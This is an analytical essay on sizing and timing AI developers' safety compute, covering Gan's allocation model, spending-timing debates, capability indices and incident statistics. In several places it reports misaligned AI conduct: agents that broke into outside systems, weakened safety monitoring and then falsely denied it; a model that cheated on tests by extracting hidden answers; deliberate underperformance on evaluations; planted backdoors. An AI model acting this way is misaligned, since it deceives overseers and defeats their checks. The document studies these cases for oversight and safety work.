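The last two values differ by a factor of 3,400, but their budgets differ by a factor of only 2.5. Each halving removes half as much risk as the one before, so a large increase in the value of safety justifies relatively few more halvings. If a halving cost $1 billion, the bottom row's budget would rise to $17 billion. In this example, an error about effectiveness matters much more than an error about the value of life. The bottom row illustrates the pattern but isn't a realistic target, because no real safety method is likely to halve the hazard twenty times at a constant price.

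Gan infers a value in the same way, but measures the sacrifice in services that customers lose. A regulator caps that loss at 11.5 percent of what customers would receive during the 18 months of full-speed development. If all the extra compute comes from customers and the shares stay constant, the cap lets the developer raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. From there, giving up another 1 percent of services would lower the chance by about 1.1 percentage points. A regulator that stops at this cap has judged that a 1.1-point reduction is worth no more than 1 percent of services. Raising the cap to 34.5 percent lowers the chance to 40.9 percent, and raising it to 69.1 percent lowers the chance to 31.2 percent. Between those two caps, each extra 1 percent of services lowers the chance by only about 0.3 points.

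The cap also determines how a developer should value safety research as it goes along. In Gan's model, one more unit of safety knowledge is worth the cumulative hazard still ahead, because knowledge lowers all of that hazard by the same proportion. At the start of full-speed development the hazard ahead is 1.386, so research that cuts all later hazard by 1 percent prevents about 0.014 of it. The developer should move compute from customers to safety until

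$$A \times k = \nu \times b.$$

Here $A$ is the hazard still ahead, $k$ is the knowledge gained by giving safety research one more unit of compute share, and $b$ is the value of the services customers lose as a result. The cap on lost services implies an exchange rate $\nu$ between services and hazard. A tighter cap makes $\nu$ larger, so fewer chips move to safety.

A regulator can instead cap risk and calculate how much customers lose as a result. In a companion paper, Gan caps the hazard at about 5 percent a month and lets no stage of development arrive more than a year late. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, customers lose 4.1 percent of five years of services under the plan with the smallest loss among those Gan compares. If the regulator has to allow for research being about 30 percent less productive, they lose 13 percent. Good evidence that research is not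 that weak would therefore save customers almost 9 percent, which is a rough estimate of what measuring effectiveness is worth.

Using a cap moves the judgment to whoever picks the 11.5 percent or the 5 percent, and Gan presents the service cap as a choice. But others can check that judgment. A board that approves a 1 percent limit may not realize that it has valued avoiding a catastrophe at less than 2 percent of the company's worth. This can be calculated, but only if the board has some estimate of how effective the spending is, which a cap needs as much as Jones's formula does.

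### Fixing an amount or fixing a price

Once a developer has a value for safety, it can tell its safety team how many chips to use, or it can set a price and let the team take every chip that would earn less than that price from customers. The two methods give the same result if the developer knows all the costs and benefits in advance. If it doesn't, the rule in Weitzman (2019), *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, is that a price is better when the benefit of one more unit changes more slowly than its cost as the amount grows, and a fixed amount is better when the benefit changes faster.

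Suppose the developer expects 10,000 safety chips to be the right number, because one more chip would then be worth $10 an hour to both safety and customers. Each further 1,000 chips displaces more valuable customer work and raises the hourly cost of the next chip by $1. A chip could turn out to be worth $5 an hour more or less to customers than expected. With a price of $10, the safety team would take 5,000 chips if customer demand is high and 15,000 if it is low.

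If the value of the next safety chip falls steeply, by $4 for every 1,000 chips added, the best number of safety chips is 9,000 when demand is high and 11,000 when demand is low. A fixed amount of 10,000 is then off by 1,000, while the price leads to a number that is off by 4,000. If the value falls by only 25 cents per 1,000 chips, the best numbers are 6,000 and 14,000, so the fixed amount is off by 4,000 and the number the price leads to is off by 1,000.

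The same trade-off applies to rules for whole companies. Gan compares a cap on hazard, which lets the length of the delay vary, with fixed compute shares, which let the risk vary. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips AI developers use, to fund safety research. Such a tax would also make compute for safety work more expensive, unless the government exempted it. Its effects may also depend on where it falls. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on AI capacity leaves people better off in one industry and worse off in the other.

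Nobody has measured how quickly the benefits of safety compute change as a developer adds more, so the developer has to judge whether they change quickly or slowly. For monitoring, they probably change quickly near full coverage, since one unmonitored set of tests was enough for OpenAI's July incident. A fixed requirement to monitor every run above a given capability therefore suits this work. Exploratory research has no obvious point where losing a few chips would be disastrous, and estimates that Gan cites suggest that customers value the next chip much more as their share shrinks. Both points favor setting a price for research, well above what the company's own losses would justify.

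## Should safety money be spent early or late?

Suppose a developer faces the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, and a research program would halve all the hazard that comes after it. If the developer finishes the program at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls to 50 percent. If the developer finishes it after half the hazard has passed, the program halves only the rest, and the chance is about 65 percent. Even a discovery at that point that removed all the remaining hazard would only match the early program, leaving the chance at 50 percent.

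Methods developed on today's models may work less well on later ones, which weakens the case for early research. Suppose the early program delivers only part of its protection against every model from the start. The late program cuts total hazard by a quarter, so the early program is still better if it cuts hazard by more than that, which takes just over 41 percent of a halving on a log scale. If the early program instead works fully at first and fades only in the second half, it is better as long as it still gives some protection in that half.

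The example assumes that both programs cost the same. In practice, how much customers lose when a chip-hour goes to safety research, and how much researchers learn from it, may vary from month to month.

### Gan's model, step by step

Gan works out when a single developer should spend on safety during the 18 months before an AI surpasses top human experts. The developer's compute, $K$, doubles every six months. At each moment the developer divides it among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares $x$, $s$ and $i$, with $x + s + i = 1$. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The 5 percent is an assumption, though Anthropic has estimated from rough labels that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

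Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK},$$

where $\phi(F)$ is how productive a model of capability $F$ is as a researcher. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models do faster research. At full speed progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end.

Safety knowledge, $S$, grows at the rate

$$\dot S = \sigma\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}\right).$$

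Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share only doubles that half. Safety productivity, $\sigma$, is constant at 0.086 a month.

The hazard combines state hazard, $h$, and step hazard, $k$, and knowledge scales both down:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

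At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes up only the last three months.

Customers receive services worth $e^{-rt}\sqrt{q(F)\,iK}$ a month. Here $q$ is model quality, which also rises tenfold, and $r$ is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Because of the square root, each extra chip is worth less to customers than the one before.

The developer chooses the shares that minimize cumulative hazard, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of services, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit accounts for a rival that could take the lead if the delay were longer.

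### Why safety comes early relative to customers

At the best allocation, the last chip in safety is worth as much as the last chip serving customers. With $A$ for the hazard still ahead, Gan's formulas turn that condition into

$$\frac{A\,\sigma}{4\sqrt{0.05\,s}} = \nu\,\frac{e^{-rt}\sqrt{qK}}{2\sqrt{i}},$$

where $\nu$ is the exchange rate between services and hazard. Solving for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, and dropping everything that stays constant, gives

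$$\frac{s}{i} \;\propto\; \frac{A^2\,e^{2rt}}{q\,K}.$$

The ratio of safety research to serving customers is highest near the start and falls over time, a result Gan calls front-loading. Three forces lower it. The hazard ahead, $A$, shrinks, so new knowledge has less left to protect against. Total compute, $K$, and model quality, $q$, both rise, so a given share of compute serves customers better. Discounting works against the decline because it makes later services count for less, but at 3 percent a year its effect is weak.

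By month nine of full-speed development, the ratio has fallen to about 22 percent of its starting value. Compute growth alone would cut it by about 65 percent, and quality alone by about a third. The shrinking of $A$ would cut it by only about 12 percent, because about 6 percent of the hazard has passed by then, and discounting raises it by less than 5 percent. If research keeps half the compute and the developer starts with 34 percent in safety and 16 percent in customer service, the two shares have roughly swapped by month nine.

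In this model, the case for spending early therefore comes mostly from the growing value of customer compute, and fairly little from the hazard itself.

### What the calibrated model finds

Gan's 11.5 percent cap on lost services equals about 2.1 months of average service. A constant safety share that reaches this cap leaves a 57.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The best rule that varies the share over time, without changing capability research, lowers that chance to 51 percent. It starts by giving safety more than a third of compute, then cuts that share in stages to the usual 5 percent.

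"Early" is relative, because the rule doesn't lower safety's share of compute to 5 percent until capability reaches the halfway mark, which takes about 15 months at full speed. A simpler rule, which puts 25.8 percent of compute into safety for about a year and 5 percent after that, does nearly as well. It leaves a 52.1 percent chance.

If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the best rule lowers it to 14 percent. The change looks smaller, but the rule removes about 49 percent of cumulative hazard in both cases.

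The levels of risk and safety productivity both rest on the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments. Gan sets safety productivity so that a year's pause at the start gives a 40 percent chance of a good outcome, but the group gave that figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors enforce a risk limit. The best rule reaches about 51 percent with Gan's figure, but about 43 percent if the pause would give a 30 percent chance, and only about 58 percent if it would give 50.

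### Who should give up the chips

Taking extra safety compute from capability research delays models, but taking it from customers does not. In Gan's scenario, the knowledge gained during the delay outweighs the added state hazard, so a chip taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers.

The delay also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the chips that capability research would free up once it finished. How much the wait for chips matters depends on whether customers could use them. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when a developer already devotes 14.8 percent to it.

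| Source of the extra point | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Research, if customers can use all the released chips | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Customers are the cheaper source if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after research finishes, and research is cheaper if they could use less.

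The threshold depends heavily on research's starting share of compute. If that share is above 64 percent, compute for safety should come from research, however much compute customers can use, because a developer with that much research compute loses little time by giving up one percentage point of it. If the share is below 42 percent, the compute should come from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. An outside estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is about half. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety compute by slowing capability research. The figures support that only loosely, because they also include free users, internal use and some safety work.

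When the safety effort is large, it also becomes better to take chips from capability research than from customers. The more chips customers have given up, the more each further chip is worth to them, and above a safety budget of about 30 percent of services, research should contribute even if customers could use every chip this freed. But if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces hazard less per chip than taking compute from customers, because the extra months add exposure and little knowledge.

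Gan also assumes that capability research stops at the end of the 18 months. Developers will probably continue it, so they would have fewer chips to hand over. A delay would therefore hurt customers less than the scenario suggests, which strengthens the case for taking the resources for safety from capability research.

At the 11.5 percent budget, though, whether safety compute comes from research or from customers matters less than when it is used. Allowing cuts to research improves on the best rule that takes compute only from customers by at most 0.9 percentage points, while varying the safety share over time gains 6.7 points over a constant share. The gain from cutting research rises to 8.5 points if research starts with 65 percent of compute and customers cannot use the compute freed by the cuts.

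### The case for spending later

The AI Futures Project wants most of any slowdown to come late. It objects to fixed compute shares because they add most of their extra time while capability is still low. It argues that moving too fast is riskier late in the process, and that a month of delay is worth more then because the developer has smarter AI systems to help with alignment. By contrast, where Gan's rules cut capability research, they mostly cut it at the start, so that every later model is built with more knowledge.

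The disagreement depends on how fast safety research becomes more productive. Gan first holds productivity constant, then derives how fast it would have to grow to reverse front-loading. A reversal is possible only if productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the 18 months, because better models also raise the value of serving customers. Even a tenfold rise, which Gan assumes for capability research, would not reverse front-loading on the full-speed schedule while compute growth keeps favoring customers.

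That growth favors customers only because Gan ties the speed of safety research to its share of compute rather than the amount it uses. This is hard to believe if AI systems do the research, since more chips would let more of them work at once. If the compute-using half of safety research instead speeds up with the square root of total compute, the growth terms cancel, as Gan notes, and most of the reason to spend early disappears.

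Poor transfer of safety knowledge to new models also favors waiting, since knowledge produced later has to carry over to fewer of them. Gan considers a case where knowledge produced at the start provides half as much protection by the end. This loss alone does not reverse the case for spending early, but it could when combined with a threefold rise in productivity.

A different argument for later spending comes from models of economic growth. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) found that a society may come to value safety over further growth in consumption. An earlier summary of the same research, also titled *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013), explains that another television adds little to an already comfortable life, while extra days to enjoy that life become more valuable. Research then shifts toward saving lives. In the United States, the health-related share of research and development rose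 from about 7 percent in 1960 to more than 25 percent in 2006. Aschenbrenner extended the argument to risks that threaten everyone in a 2019 draft, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner later developed. In that model, when the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, workers and scientists move steadily into safety, however impatient people are.

Gan gets the opposite result because the cap on lost services gives every unit of service the same weight at every date, even when customers have far more of it. The growth models assume that each addition matters less as people get richer. Customers may well value services that way too. Short-run estimates of demand for language-model output suggest that their benefit rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount they get, so each doubling is worth the same. Under that assumption, compute growth and quality both drop out of the timing formula,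 leaving only the shrinking hazard and discounting, which nearly cancel in the first month of the scenario.

The table shows the results of Gan's formulas under each assumption. Research keeps 50 percent of compute, safety starts at 34 percent, and the dates and hazard are those of the full-speed case.

| Assumption | Safety share after nine months |
|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 16% |
| Safety productivity rises tenfold over the 18 months | 26% |
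| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | 28% |
| Customer benefit is logarithmic | 33% |
| Productivity rises tenfold and research speeds up with compute | 37% |

In the lower rows, a developer with a fixed budget would start below 34 percent because it would spend more later. The baseline's steep decline is the least certain part of the result. The last row combines two assumptions that fit well with AI systems doing the research. Under those assumptions, the safety share should rise for roughly the first year.

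### Whether AI can do safety research in time

Waiting for AI systems to do safety research helps only if they become good at it before the dangerous period is over. According to the Institute for Progress, a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies implies that those companies are close to fully automating AI research. Automation could speed up capability research well before it speeds up safety research.

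One informal forecast rated, from 1 to 10, how readily AI could accelerate five safety and five capability research areas. The capability areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The largest gap was in how easily researchers can get feedback on their work. A researcher who makes training cheaper can measure the savings, but it is hard to tell whether an argument in alignment theory is right, and an AI that only pretends to be aligned can pass many tests. AI companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to automate capability work.

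The scores are judgments, partly by AI models, and the gap between the averages is small. Some areas also don't fit the pattern. Testing models for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which means limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do, scored 5.78. Improving pretraining methods scored lower, at 5.37, because it depends heavily on large amounts of compute. A critic of the forecast added that much safety research consists of short tasks, but measuring the abilities of a model that can work for weeks takes weeks.

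If capability research speeds up first, a developer has fewer months in which to use better safety research. In Gan's scenario, a developer that waited until month 15 would have three months left at full speed, with three quarters of the hazard still ahead. Catching up then would be hard because adding compute to safety research has diminishing returns. Gan calculates that halving the hazard would take 2.9 months with every chip on safety research, compared with about eight months at the usual 5 percent share, so 20 times the compute makes the work only 2.7 times as fast.

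The same diminishing returns favor spreading the work out. Excluding learning that needs no compute, a 20 percent share of compute for three months produces only half as much knowledge as a 5 percent share for twelve months, although the share multiplied by the number of months is the same.

A large enough jump in productivity would change this calculation. If safety research became ten times as productive, a month of it at the usual share would remove more than half of all later hazard, making late work very valuable. A developer can prepare for that jump without depending on it by spending early on things that would make automated safety research work: clear benchmarks, deliberately misaligned models to practice on, written research proposals and software that new models can plug into. It can also give its safety researchers each new model before its capability researchers get it. Anthropic's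 14-day wait could work this way if its safety teams use the new model during it.

### What older models told philanthropic funders

Several people asked how fast a donor should spend money on AI safety before economists studied how AI developers should use their chips. A donor has a simpler choice because unspent money earns interest, while a developer can't store unused chip-hours.

Dickens models donors who decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend. They don't know in advance when artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will arrive or how much research would make it safe. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. If the typical wait is a century, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1 percent a year after that. If it is only a decade,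 they should spend 5 percent a year at first. The model supports the intuition that donors should spend faster when the danger is closer, but it assumes that money turns into research instantly.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended much faster spending. In its model, one funder with about $4 billion buys research and influence over how companies develop AI. Both have diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. As preparations accumulate, the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

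| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. The rates in the bottom right of the table are low because the curve is S-shaped, so when safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A later simulation that allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs gave more modest rates, either a fixed 4 to 6 percent a year or about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent after that.

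Trammell, the economist who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, objected that one result depended on the unit of money. The model allowed for a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive and can spend its reserves. It calculated the benefit by raising the amount spent to one power before the alarm and a different power after it, so changing the unit could change which looked better. Suppose the powers are 0.5 before the alarm and 0.4 after it. Counted in millions, $100 million buys 10 units of benefit before and 6.3 after. Counted in billions, the same money buys 0.32 before and 0.40 after, so waiting looks better. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so this error doesn't affect the table above. Trammell still thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable, and pointed out that a single-funder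 model can't describe how donors respond to each other.

The limits on how fast a field can absorb money also apply to developers. Commenters doubted that there were enough good projects to spend so much faster, and suspected that some further spending would do harm. Cook and Corlouer let users choose whether research is serial, where progress depends on a few hard problems that only a few people can solve, or parallel, where more people can work at once. Both settings led to faster spending than their default. They had not expected this result for serial research and planned to look into it, so it is only weak evidence that a bottleneck justifies faster spending.

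### A required share that rises and falls

All these models are about when to spend a given amount. Cotton-Barratt's "safety tax function" instead describes how much safety work is needed in total to keep a technology acceptably safe at each level of capability, as a percentage of the total work on its capabilities.

Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had found error-correcting codes, they could apply them to every later noisy signal at little cost, so the percentage of spending required for safety falls after such a solution exists. Computer security, by contrast, keeps needing new work because each advance in software gives attackers new openings. Many technologies probably fall in between, with safety spending that peaks while people solve the main problem and then settles at a lower, permanent level. Since nobody can make a technology perfectly safe, the required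 spending follows a different curve over time for each level of risk that people will accept. For AI these curves could lie far apart, because people disagree so much about how hard the problem is.

A developer may have to spend at a rate well above the peak of the curve, as this example shows.

| Capability work so far | Safety work required so far | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
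| 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 400 | 60 | 15% |

The tax never exceeds 25 percent. But a developer that has done only the required 10 units of safety work at the first stage must do 40 more during the next 100 units of capability work, a rate of 40 percent. If it had done safety work at a rate of 25 percent from the start, it would have reached the required total of 50 units in time. This works only if useful research can begin before the more capable models exist. After the peak, the developer needs just 10 more units during 200 units of capability work, or 5 percent.

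Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety requirement for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Gan's 18 months end at about the point where that stage begins, and the baseline assumes that the danger ends there too. If the danger continues, the hazard ahead shrinks more slowly, so the safety share should fall more slowly. A developer that followed the best baseline rule would be back at a 5 percent safety share, relying on knowledge it had already built up, just as the requirement approached its peak.

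## Which signals should move the budget?

A safety budget could follow capability scores, incident counts, test results or expert opinion. A good signal changes early enough for spending to prevent harm, and it tracks the risk that the spending reduces. It is also steady enough that a change in the signal usually means a change in the risk, and it is hard for the people whose budget depends on it to manipulate. Every signal available today fails at least one of these four criteria.

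### What the Texas City explosion taught regulators

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found that BP's managers had also been misled, because they judged the refinery's safety largely by its low rate of personal injuries.

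Injuries at a refinery mostly come from slips, falls and mishandled tools. Explosions come from worn equipment, broken alarms and unsafe start-up procedures. At BP's refinery these problems were getting worse, and one unit's vent stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years. The injury rate reflected none of this, and BP set targets of cutting the refinery's budget by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005.

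Safety regulators distinguish leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which record it afterward. In 2006, Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised companies to pair one of each for every important safeguard. A refinery might track the share of tank level alarms that staff tested on schedule (leading) and the number of tanks that overflowed (lagging). If staff test every alarm on time and tanks still overflow, the tests are checking the wrong thing.

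In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard that the Chemical Safety Board had recommended. It sorts incidents into four tiers: large leaks, smaller leaks, occasions when a safety system had to step in, and lapses in routine discipline such as overdue maintenance. Lapses are far more common than large leaks, so a company has enough of them to notice a trend.

For an AI developer, offensive answers and leaks of customer data resemble the slips and falls. A decline in them is little evidence about whether the developer could lose control of a model. A blocked attempt by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) to reach the internet without permission resembles the third tier. The share of agent runs that no monitor covers belongs in the fourth. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests that the company's monitoring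 did not cover. Counting unmonitored runs would have revealed that gap before any harm occurred.

### Capability indices

A model needs dangerous capabilities before it can cause harm with them, so capability usually rises before harm does. The broadest public measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Few models have results on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models that have results on several. A model scores higher by doing well on the harder benchmarks.

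Epoch AI explains that the scale has no maximum and that a point doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in test accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares that model with its rivals, puts the best score now at 173. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

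The index is too noisy to guide a monthly budget. The leading score rises by little more than one point a month. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. Scores also change after the fact. Claude Opus 4.5 has 150 points in one Epoch table and 152 in another, a difference of about seven weeks of progress.

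In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit METR measures the capability of AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

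The measure works only if the set includes tasks that the model fails, and those are running out. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that a month later Claude Opus 4.6 got an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR now considers any estimate from that set unreliable if it is above 16 hours.

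Cheating adds a larger error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden answers more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. Its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller, or about four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of growth, the length of Gan's entire scenario.

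Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the measure on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

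Other evidence suggests that the indices overstate what models can do in a workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the ECI on real tasks from Epoch, and both fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecasts and real use is growing.

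That gap is less comforting for safety than for business forecasts. Developers train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as breaking into a server, so a model can be a poor research manager and a very good hacker. A developer worried about break-ins should follow its models' hacking scores and treat the general index as background.

Public scores can also miss a developer's unreleased models, which matter most to it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Anthropic's own tests in 2026 showed faster capability growth, while Epoch's index showed no speedup as of August. METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration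 is clear only if unreleased models are included. A developer can use its internal scores, but an outsider who relies on the public index will see the speedup late.

If a high test score triggers a costly requirement, a company has a reason to train its models to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested skill, which would reveal a hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also suggests keeping some tests private.

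### From capability to required safety effort

Even with a perfect capability index, a developer could not set a safety budget without knowing how much more safety work each gain in capability requires.

Suppose the hazard a developer would face with no safety knowledge doubles each time capability rises by a certain number of ECI points, and capability rises by 14 points a year. The actual hazard then stays constant only if safety research halves it as often as capability growth doubles it. The table shows the share of compute this would take under Gan's formula for how fast research builds knowledge.

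| ECI points for the hazard to double | Time for the hazard to double | Safety share that keeps the hazard constant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 months | 0.6% |
| 7 | 6 months | 14% |
| 3.5 | 3 months | 96% |

The index rises at the same speed in every row, so a developer that knew its exact ECI score but not its row could justify spending almost nothing or almost everything.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure the exchange rate. The "alignment burden" of a risk is the amount of some resource, such as compute or training examples, that a given method needs to bring a model's failure rate below a fixed target. Canale models it as a power law,

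$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $r$ is the risk, $a_r$ is a constant and $\alpha_r$ is the exponent to measure. A model ten times larger needs about 4 times as much safety work if the exponent is 0.6, 10 times as much if it is 1, and 32 times as much if it is 1.5. If the developer's total budget also grows tenfold, a 5 percent safety share could fall to 2 percent in the first case and would have to rise to 16 percent in the last.

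Canale ran two studies and fixed the analysis plan for each in advance. One used public data from an experiment on eight text classifiers, which do jobs such as spotting spam and ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The original researchers had repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the attacks. Canale calculated how much compute each model needed to hold attacks to a success rate of 10 percent or less. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The compute needed fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

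That estimate may be too low, because the smaller models went through more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably raised their costs. The estimate also depends on the method, since no model of any size reached the target when the training used a weaker kind of attack.

In the other study, Canale trained small corrective add-ons for Qwen2.5, a family of open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and measured how much training each correction took. The corrections targeted false answers, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), risky stated preferences such as a wish for power, and a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Canale planted the backdoor, then tried to remove it both with and without knowledge of the trigger.

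| Failure to correct | Exponent (interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | Survived at four of five sizes |

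The results for false answers and risky preferences held up on a second family of models, though the preferences result depended on the smallest model. These two exponents are encouraging, but they probably understate the burden for larger models. Both rose toward 1 among the larger Qwen2.5 models, and Canale proves that this should happen whenever a burden combines several parts with different exponents. Suppose one part starts at 9 units and grows with an exponent of 0.5, and another starts at 1 unit and grows with an exponent of 1.2. The total is 10 units at the start and 44 when the model is ten times larger. Extending that trend would give 196 units at a hundred times the original size, but the true total would be 341, because the second part would have grown from a tenth of the burden to nearly three quarters of it.

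The estimates also leave out the work of finding failures. Evaluation alone took 45 to 71 percent of the computing time on models of 3 billion parameters and up. The backdoor shows why this work matters. With the trigger known, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every model size, but without it, 4,096 examples usually failed. Deception by a capable model would be more like the case with the unknown trigger, for which the study gives no exponent. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

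A failure's frequency can be a poor guide to how much to spend on fixing it. Before any correction, the rate at which Qwen models agreed with the user rose with model size from 61 percent to 96 percent, yet the larger models did not need more examples to correct it. The backdoor, though rare, was very hard to fix.

### Counting incidents

Incidents are evidence of what models do outside tests. Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied having done so.

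Counts this small change a lot by luck. If incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, a count of 19 is consistent with an average anywhere from about 11 to 30. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in one quarter and five in the next. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each of the 15 was equally likely to fall in either quarter, so the chance that five or fewer fall in the later one is about 15 percent. Halving is stronger evidence of a real change when the counts are larger. A fall from 20 to 10 would happen by luck about 5 percent of the time, and a fall from 40 to 20 less than 1 percent. Real incidents also come in clusters, because one badly trained model can cause several, so luck affects the counts more than these figures suggest.

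No catastrophe has occurred, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ trials without an event rule out only rates above roughly $3/n$. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a hazard of 8 percent a month. Ruling out a hazard above 0.1 percent a month would take 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a catastrophe.

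If a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent monthly hazard seem equally likely, one year without an incident barely changes that estimate. It would take about 20 such years to lower the probability of the higher hazard to one in ten, and AI models change completely in much less time.

An incident count also depends on how much work agents do. Ten incidents in a million hours of agent work is a worse record than 15 in three million. Developers know how many hours their agents run, so they can report incidents per hour, although an hour with a stronger model may carry more risk than an hour with a weaker one.

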